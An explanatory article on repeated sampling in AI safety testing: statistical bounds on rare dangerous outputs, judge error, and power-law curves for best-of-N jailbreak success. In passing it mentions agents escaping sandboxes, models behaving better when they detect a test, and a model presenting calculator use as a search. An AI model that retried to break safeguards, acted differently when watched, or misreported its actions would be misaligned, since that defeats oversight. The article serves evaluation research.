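# Repeated sampling in AI safety evaluations: finding, estimating and containing rare dangerous behaviors

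## What does running the same test many times reveal?

In AI safety testing, repeated sampling means giving a model the same task many times and counting how often it does something dangerous. Developers and outside researchers test models for behavior such as explaining how to make a weapon, deceiving a user or breaking out of the computer that hosts the test. In many of these tests, the model gets each task only once or a few times. But a language model can respond differently each time, so a dangerous answer may appear only after thousands of tries.

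A *prompt* is the text that a model receives. A *run* (or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output or action. For a chatbot, a run can be a single reply. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a run. Testers usually put agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agents can reach.

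The *per-run probability*, written p, is the chance that a single run of a given task shows the behavior being tested for. The *judge* decides whether a run showed it, and can be a program that checks whether a file changed, a second model with grading instructions, or a person. The judge's mistakes matter more as the behavior gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, and the behavior occurs in one run in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber correct detections by about ten to one.

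### Where the randomness comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Early draws matter a lot because all later ones depend on them. A reply that happens to open with "Sure" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "I can't".

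A setting called temperature, T, widens or narrows the distribution. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at T = 1 a reply to some harmful request opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with compliance 0.1% of the time, and ignore all other openings. At T = 2 the compliant opening rises to about 3%. At T = 0.5 it falls to about one in a million. As T approaches zero, the software simply takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, and the compliant opening disappears from view. The model's scores have not changed at all.

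Testing with greedy decoding can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open, safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak (wording crafted to get around safety training). With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. A request also counts toward the larger figures if the judge labels just one of its 10,000 replies harmful, even if that verdict is wrong.

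A model can still give unsafe answers at temperature 0, and its answers can vary between runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran the same prompts many times at several temperatures. In a calibration test, the small model Gemma 3N E4B failed in about 5.5% of runs at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main experiment, GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate instead fell from roughly 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, though about 6 of those 8 percentage points were gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure. Some failures at temperature 0 presumably occur because the model's most likely answer to a prompt is a bad one. But 100 runs per prompt at that temperature found failures in many more risk categories than three runs had, which should not happen if the models and the judge gave identical output every time.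 One likely reason is that servers round and group their calculations differently from moment to moment, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

### Ability and propensity

Repeating a test serves a different purpose depending on whether the test measures ability, such as whether an agent can escape its sandbox, or propensity, such as whether it will escape when its job is to fix a bug. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also distinguishes between what a model can do and how it is likely to behave in real use.

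In an ability test, the tester tells the agent to escape, gives it tools and time, and lets it try repeatedly in search of a success. One verified success in 1,000 attempts shows that escape is possible under those conditions, even if the other 999 fail. The failures help estimate p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Someone who can keep retrying needs 1/p attempts on average. Testers often report such results as best-of-N, which counts a task as a hit if any of N attempts succeeds.

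Repeating a propensity test estimates how often an agent tries to escape when nothing in the prompt asks it to. If it escapes once in 1,000 runs, the 999 uneventful runs are needed to calculate that rate. The one escape also shows that the agent is capable of escaping. An agent that never escapes may lack either the tendency or the skill, and the propensity test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A clean record from a weak model is therefore poor evidence about how its more capable successor will behave.

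The measured rate of a dangerous behavior also depends on the test conditions, including whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In a check by OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified real user traffic as an evaluation 5.4% of the time and material from traditional evaluations as an evaluation almost 100% of the time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, repeating that test many times will give a precise estimate that is still too low for real use.

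### The chance of at least one event

Suppose each run shows the behavior with probability p, independently of all the others. A single run is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one event in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of events is np. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the chance of seeing something depends almost entirely on the expected count. An expected count of 1 gives a 63% chance of at least one event, and an expected count of 3 gives 95%.

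| Runs (n) | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Take the middle column. A team that runs the task 1,000 times will see nothing about nine times in ten, although the behavior is there. At 10,000 runs, the number at which one might naively expect to catch a one-in-10,000 event, more than a third of such teams would still come away with a clean result. It takes about 30,000 runs to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. (Going backward, from a count to limits on p, requires confidence bounds.)

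If a model answers n queries, each with probability p of harm, the expected number of harmful outputs, np, approximates the chance of at least one only when np is well below 1. Angell and colleagues equate the two in an example with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm, so that np = 1. Harmful outputs would average one a day, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is 63%, and about 37% of days would pass without any.

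Real use involves many different prompts, and p varies among them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the per-run probability for one particular prompt its *elicitation probability*. If prompt i has elicitation probability p_i, and each of n prompts gets one run, the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

which they call the aggregate risk. It reduces to the simpler formula when every p_i is the same. It can be large even when no single prompt looks worrying, because many small probabilities add up.

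### Thousands of test prompts, billions of messages

Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes a hypothetical jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts and so looks useless, but works after a million attempts in the real world.

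ChatGPT's usage figures illustrate the gap in scale between testing and deployment. By mid-2025, it had over 700 million weekly users and received more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, so the message count is probably higher now. Even at 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior that occurs on average once per million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. A test of 1,000 representative prompts, each run once, would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

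Much larger tests narrow the gap but don't close it. OpenAI's deployment simulation method takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Although its study used about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior slightly rarer than that could occur more than 12,000 times daily. OpenAI also warns that a million-sample run will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Using the formula, the chance of catching such a failure is about 9.5%.

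These multiplications assume that the deployed model faces the same mix of prompts as the tested one, which is often untrue. Deployed models get more inputs, and more varied ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding examples of rare model behavior, uses this difference to explain why a behavior absent from testing can still appear after release. Running the same test prompts more times increases the volume of testing but not its variety.

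### Three sources of rarity

A behavior that occurs in one run in 10,000 overall might be a *rare output* that any prompt produces once in 10,000 runs. It might come from a *rare prompt*, where one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behavior nearly every time and the rest never do. For an agent, it might also come from a *rare state* of the environment, such as a password left in a log file or a server that times out at a critical moment.

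The overall rate is the same in all three cases, but the same test has very different chances of finding the behavior. Suppose a team runs 100 prompts 1,000 times each, for a total of 100,000 runs. If the behavior is a rare output, the team should see it about ten times and is almost certain to see it at least once. If it comes from a rare prompt, the team finds it only if one of the 100 prompts is a trigger, which has about a 1% chance of happening.

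Spending the budget on 100,000 different prompts, with one run each, would almost certainly catch both kinds of failure, but every hit would look the same, as a single bad run on a single prompt. Rerunning that prompt tells the two apart. A trigger prompt will fail again straight away, while an ordinary prompt that gave a rare output will probably stay clean for thousands of runs. The two also need different remedies, because a developer can study and patch a trigger but has no such target when a small probability is spread over every prompt. Jones and colleagues measure triggers separately with the *behavior frequency*, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

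Neither way of allocating the runs will find a rare state if every run starts from an identical copy of the sandbox and the state never arises there. OpenAI notes that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the contents of a code repository, network responses and temporary faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the environment can change a rate, though not from a clear case of a rare state, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate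 that with a perfect copy of the environment their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The table also assumes that runs are independent, which fails in the rare-prompt case. With 100 prompts and 1,000 runs each, the expected count is ten whether the behavior is a rare output or comes from a rare prompt. The chance of seeing it at least once is nearly 100% in the first case but 1% in the second, because the runs of a trigger prompt all show the behavior together. Any shared cause can link runs in this way. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and lists serving faults and rate limits among the things that could link one run to the next. The expected count np is still correct when runs are linked, provided that each run has probability p when taken alone, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independence. For example, if some hidden condition made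 10,000 runs either all show a one-in-10,000 behavior or all stay clean, the chance of seeing it would be one in 10,000 rather than the 63% in the table.

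## What do zero, one or a few dangerous events prove?

The formula for the chance of seeing at least one event starts from a known rate. Testers usually have a count instead, often zero, and want to know which rates could have produced it.

Suppose a team makes n independent runs and sees no events. By convention, the team rules out any per-run probability p so high that a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The limit is the p that gives a clean record exactly a 5% chance:

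(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The shortcut is crude at n = 10 (30%, against an exact 25.9%) but close by n = 100 (3%, against 2.95%).

If 1,000 runs produce no events, the exact 95% upper bound on the event rate is 0.299%. A model with that rate would produce about 3,000 events in a million uses, yet one in 20 teams that tested it 1,000 times would see none. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs with no events.

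*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a clean result there gives a bound of 0.14%. Kaur thinks critics go too far in calling such benchmarks nearly worthless, since 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a 1% rate. However, these benchmarks are far too small to rule out rates of one in 10,000 or lower.

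The bound applies only to the mix of prompts tested, and it assumes independent runs. Benchmark prompts often come in families written from the same template, so their results tend to be correlated. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. That would raise the bound from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

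When an agent can keep trying, the number of attempts that a test with no successes can support depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent ten times from just before each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support up to 169 attempts with at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, they support only 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

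### One to five events

Once a team has seen k events, it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. For 1,000 runs the intervals are:

| Events in 1,000 runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Events per million uses |
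|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 25 to 5,600 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.024% to 0.72% | 240 to 7,200 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.062% to 0.87% | 620 to 8,700 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.11% to 1.02% | 1,100 to 10,200 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% | 1,600 to 11,600 |

(For zero events this method gives an upper end of 0.37% instead of 0.30%, because it allows 2.5% on each side where the earlier bound put the whole 5% on one.)

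A single event leaves the rate very uncertain. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 220 times the lower end, compared with about seven times when there are five events.

Small counts are also a poor basis for ranking models. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases for Claude and two in 90 for Gemini. The exact intervals are 0.69% to 9.43% and 0.27% to 7.80%, so the counts give almost no reason to prefer either model. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

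The meaning of a count also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported four prompts out of 328 on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience, can't be calculated from the card.

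### Similar scores, different failure rates

When models fail several percent of the time, a few thousand runs produce enough failures to compare them. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. The study treats each response as a binomial trial, with a fixed probability of failure for a given model, prompt and temperature. Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

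In a conventional test with three runs per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 runs per prompt at the same temperature, Broadwater estimated 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS and 19,504 for Gemma. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
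| Harmful answers only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that never explicitly refuse | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse by every definition, but most of its failures are answers that hedge or deflect without explicitly refusing. Someone worried only about usable harmful instructions might not count these answers as failures.

Broadwater presents the contrast as something repetition uncovers, which seems only partly right. More runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. Under the benchmark's scoring, which gives half credit for a missing refusal, the label rates from the 100-run test give scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Those are well below 0.989 and 0.978, and the drop is hard to attribute to chance when the prompts and temperature are the same. Something else probably differed between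 the two phases, perhaps how the responses were graded. Repetition does explain why fewer prompts kept a perfect record, since each had 100 chances to fail instead of three.

### Adding what the tester already believes

A 95% confidence bound comes from a method that errs at most 5% of the time. It does not give a 95% probability that p lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, a tester needs to start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over p set before the test, and update it with Bayes' rule.

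The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). After k events in n runs, the tester adds the k events to a and the n − k clean runs to b, which gives Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The table shows how three testers would read the same 1,000 clean runs.

| Prior belief | 95% bound before the test | 95% bound after |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.30% |
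| Rate averages 1%: Beta(5, 495) | 1.8% | 0.61% |
| Rate already very low: Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.030% | 0.027% |

With the flat prior, the bound almost exactly matches the rule of three. A tester might hold the 1% prior because the previous model misbehaved 5 times in 500 runs, and after the clean record that tester's bound is twice as high as the flat prior gives. The confident tester's bound is 11 times lower than the flat prior gives, but it was nearly that low before the test began, so whether to believe it depends on where the prior came from.

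We can also judge how strong a result is as evidence by comparing how likely it is under two candidate rates. Using Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, seeing no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, since both rates usually produce no harmful answers. One harmful answer in 520 is still evidence for 0.5% over 1%, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would typically produce five.

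Experts often can't supply a full prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what can be claimed safely in such cases. If someone is 95% sure that p is below 0.3% and has no view about the remaining 5%, the worst case is that p is 1 in that remainder. The chance of a failure on the next run could then be as high as 5.3%, with nearly all of it coming from the 5% doubt.

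### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants encountered these limits decades ago. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone can't show that software meets such a target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000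 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy can make a system fail less often, but showing how much less still requires a long test. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, the system takes a majority vote, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But a test can confirm independence only if it is long enough to observe joint failures. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a filter placed behind it also assumes independence.

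Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer has no prior knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure, they should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. For separate runs and a flat prior, the chance that the next m runs are all clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean runs, there is about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 are all clean and about a 0.1% chance that the next million are. Strong prior beliefs would justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence to support such beliefs. For example, past success with a development method supports only modest claims about the next product.

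People drew opposite lessons from this. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describes practitioners who reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Others cited the argument to defend the existing aviation practice of certifying software on the basis of good engineering, without a numerical demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They also deny ever having set a universal limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while recognizing how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability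 that way.

Language models can be quicker to test than flight controllers. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would take 16 days. Chatbot replies are quick to generate and many copies of a model can run at once, so a few million runs are feasible. Angell and colleagues drew about three million replies from each of their models. Testing an agent on a task that takes hours is much more like testing a flight controller.

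Cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that once such tests are feasible, more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the component that decides whether each output was correct (in AI testing, the judge).

### When the judge is wrong

If a model behaves dangerously in one run in 10,000, then 100,000 runs will include about ten dangerous ones. A judge that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would be respectable on most tasks. Here it would flag about nine dangerous runs and 100 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flags would be correct, and the apparent rate would be 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate.

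Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general relationship:

reported rate = (share of true events caught) × p + (false-flag rate) × (1 − p)

When p is far below the false-flag rate, the reported rate mostly reflects the judge's errors. Best-of-N scoring makes this worse because every attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, it will credit 39.5% of requests with a success after 50 attempts, even if every attempt failed.

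Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the result depended heavily on the judge. They sent Llama 2-7B 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and measured the share of requests that produced at least one success. The share was 100% with a keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model (Qwen3-30B) instructed to score whether a response was specific and convincing, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

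The 50% figure isn't settled either. Nobody has independently validated the Qwen3 judge for this task, and the manual review relied on one author's subjective criteria, though the judge and the review largely agreed. With a single response per request, the same judge had found no successes for Llama 2, so repetition still made a real difference.

Keyword matching was even less accurate on requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, where it gave a success rate of 96.0%, compared with 2.7% from the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

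If testers know how often the judge errs, they can solve the equation above for p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978:

estimated p = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (share caught − false-flag rate)

In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is the correct value. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the testers believed that the false-flag rate was 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the estimated p would be negative. Measuring the judge on 10,000 harmless runs would yield about ten false flags, and the exact interval for the rate, given ten flags, extends from 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the testers knew the rate exactly, the number of false flags would typically vary by about ten from one test to the next, which is as large as the total number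 of true events. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small or unrepresentative calibration sets can make such corrections unstable.

The rule of three also applies to small audits. In Broadwater's study, GPT-4o-mini judged 72,620 outputs, and the manual check covered 100 of them. Even finding no errors in those 100 would be consistent with an error rate of 3%, more than twice the rate at which GPT-OSS gave harmful answers.

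Finding no dangerous runs is weaker evidence of safety if the judge misses some of them. If the judge catches 90% of dangerous runs, no flags in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.33% on their rate, compared with 0.30% if it catches all of them. If it catches half, the bound is 0.6%. These adjustments assume that the misses are random. If the judge never recognizes a particular kind of dangerous run, its results can't bound the rate of that kind, no matter how many runs it checks.

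### Reviewing the flagged runs

The practical remedy is to have a more careful reviewer examine every run that the first judge flags. The reviewer might be a person, a stronger model with more instructions or, for an agent, a check of whether the file really changed or the connection opened. This is manageable because only 109 of the 100,000 transcripts need close review. A reviewer that recognizes every true event and dismisses 99% of the false flags would confirm about ten runs, nine of them real.

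That 99% has to hold for the flagged runs, which are harder to judge than average because they already looked dangerous to one judge. If the reviewer wrongly confirms a fifth of the false alarms, 20 false events remain beside the nine real ones. A second language model may well make the same mistakes as the first, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

With nine confirmed events and no false positives, the exact interval is 0.004% to 0.017%. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for missed events gives 0.005% to 0.019%, which includes the true rate of 0.01%. The uncorrected estimate of 0.109% was about 11 times the true rate.

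The tenth event goes undetected because no one reviews runs that the first judge passed. Reading 1,000 of those at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Testers can catch more dangerous runs by setting the first judge to flag more readily. If that raised its catch rate to 99% but made it flag 1% of harmless runs, the reviewer would have to read about 1,000 transcripts instead of 109. Testers can also plant known dangerous runs among the rest and count how many the judge catches, although catching all of 50 planted runs would still be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%.

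## Why does the share of prompts that fail keep rising with more attempts?

A confidence bound describes one failure rate, but a benchmark holds hundreds of prompts with very different rates. A tester who retries all of them can plot a curve of the share that have failed at least once after N attempts each. In their 10,000-reply experiment, Angell and colleagues measured how far this curve climbs for five models. They took their requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and counted a reply as harmful if a judge model scored it 0.75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

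| Model | Harmful answer in one greedy reply | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 attempts per request it had given harmful answers to more of them.

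The safety ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows, even though neither model changes. Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while model B has a 50% chance on 2% of requests and almost no chance on the rest. With one attempt per request, A fails on 0.1% of requests and B on 1%. With 10,000 attempts per request, A fails at least once on nearly all requests, while B still fails on only about 2%. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people misusing it try each request.

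### From solving problems to breaking safeguards

Researchers first studied this curve as a way to get more out of weak models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts per problem and 98.4% with 10,000.

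Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found the same kind of curve for harmful requests. They tried up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each of 159 requests, so the per-run probability averages over both the variations and the model's randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the share reached 89%.

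Both groups fitted essentially the same formula. In the notation of Hughes and colleagues it is

−log(success) = aN^(−b)

where "success" is the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts worked, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. To read it, call a prompt *broken* once any attempt has shown the behavior, and *unbroken* until then. When success is close to 1, −log(success) is close to 1 − success, the unbroken share. The formula therefore describes an unbroken share that shrinks as a power of N. Ten times as many attempts divide it by 10^b, wherever on the curve one starts.

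The law fit the data well but not perfectly. Brown and colleagues report some curves that don't follow it closely, most obviously on a set of formal proofs. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high success rates. For two models the curve flattened at large numbers of attempts, which they attribute to their grading, because human reviewers overruled some of the classifier's hits after sampling of those requests had already stopped.

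### An exponential for each prompt, a power law for the set

A power law is surprising here because a prompt that breaks with probability p on each run stays unbroken through N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% of the requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and 22% were still unbroken after 10,000. If every request had the same p, the unbroken share would have fallen to 0.59^10, or about 0.5%, after 1,000 attempts and to practically zero after 10,000.

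In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed each prompt separately, using data from both earlier studies, and found that each did follow its own exponential. The slow decline comes from averaging over prompts with different rates.

Let f(p) be the density of per-run probabilities across prompts. The unbroken share after N attempts is

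U(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

For large N, the factor (1 − p)^N is approximately e^(−Np). It is close to 1 for prompts with p far below 1/N and close to 0 for prompts with p far above it. The prompts still unbroken are therefore mostly those with rates around 1/N or lower, and the shape of f near zero determines how many of them there are. Suppose that for small p the density behaves like Cp^(b−1). Substituting z = Np, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does in a short version of the argument, gives

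U(N) ≈ C ∫ e^(−Np) p^(b−1) dp ≈ C N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

where the last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), a constant that doesn't depend on N. So the exponent b in the fitted law is a property of the prompt set. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the curve follows a power law with exponent b as N grows, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

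If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the density is flat, b is 1 and the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1). When b is below 1, the density is concentrated near zero and the unbroken share falls more slowly. If no prompt has a rate near zero, the decline does not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, where the unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had broken within the attempts allowed, so the set had no tail of very hard prompts.

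### A worked example

The beta distribution, which served as a prior for a single rate in the Bayesian calculation, can also describe how rates vary across prompts. Near zero, the density of Beta(α, β) behaves like p^(α−1), so the exponent b equals α. The exact unbroken share is

U(N) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

If failure rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.3, 3) distribution, the mean rate is 0.3/3.3, or about 9.1%, but half of the prompts have rates below 2.7%, and 9.4% have rates below one in 10,000.

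| Attempts per prompt | Unbroken, rates spread as Beta(0.3, 3) | Unbroken, every prompt at the mean rate of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 33.4% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 16.9% | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 8.5% | effectively 0 |

Since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually halves the share of prompts that have not yet failed. The share that has failed rises more slowly as attempts increase because the early attempts remove the prompts that fail easily. The average failure rate is 9.1% on the first attempt, 0.29% among prompts that survive 100 attempts, and about three in 100,000 among those that survive 10,000. The share keeps rising because some of the remaining prompts always have failure rates low enough to have survived so far but high enough to fail soon.

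Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this kind of spread always slows the curve. For a given average rate s, the share of prompts broken after N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)^N, and it reaches that limit only when every prompt has the same rate. The share can be far below the limit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defenses on the same model with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%, yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests against the first defense and on 10 against the second. If every request had had the same 4.4% chance of getting past the second defense on each attempt, about 99 of the 100 would have broken.

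The slowdown applies only to retrying the same prompts. If each run uses a new prompt drawn at random, the chance that none of n runs produces a harmful answer is (1 − s)^n, however widely the rates vary across prompts. In the Beta(0.3, 3) example, 100 people who each send a different random request will almost certainly get at least one harmful answer. One person who picks a request at random and sends it 100 times has about a one-in-three chance of getting no harmful answers.

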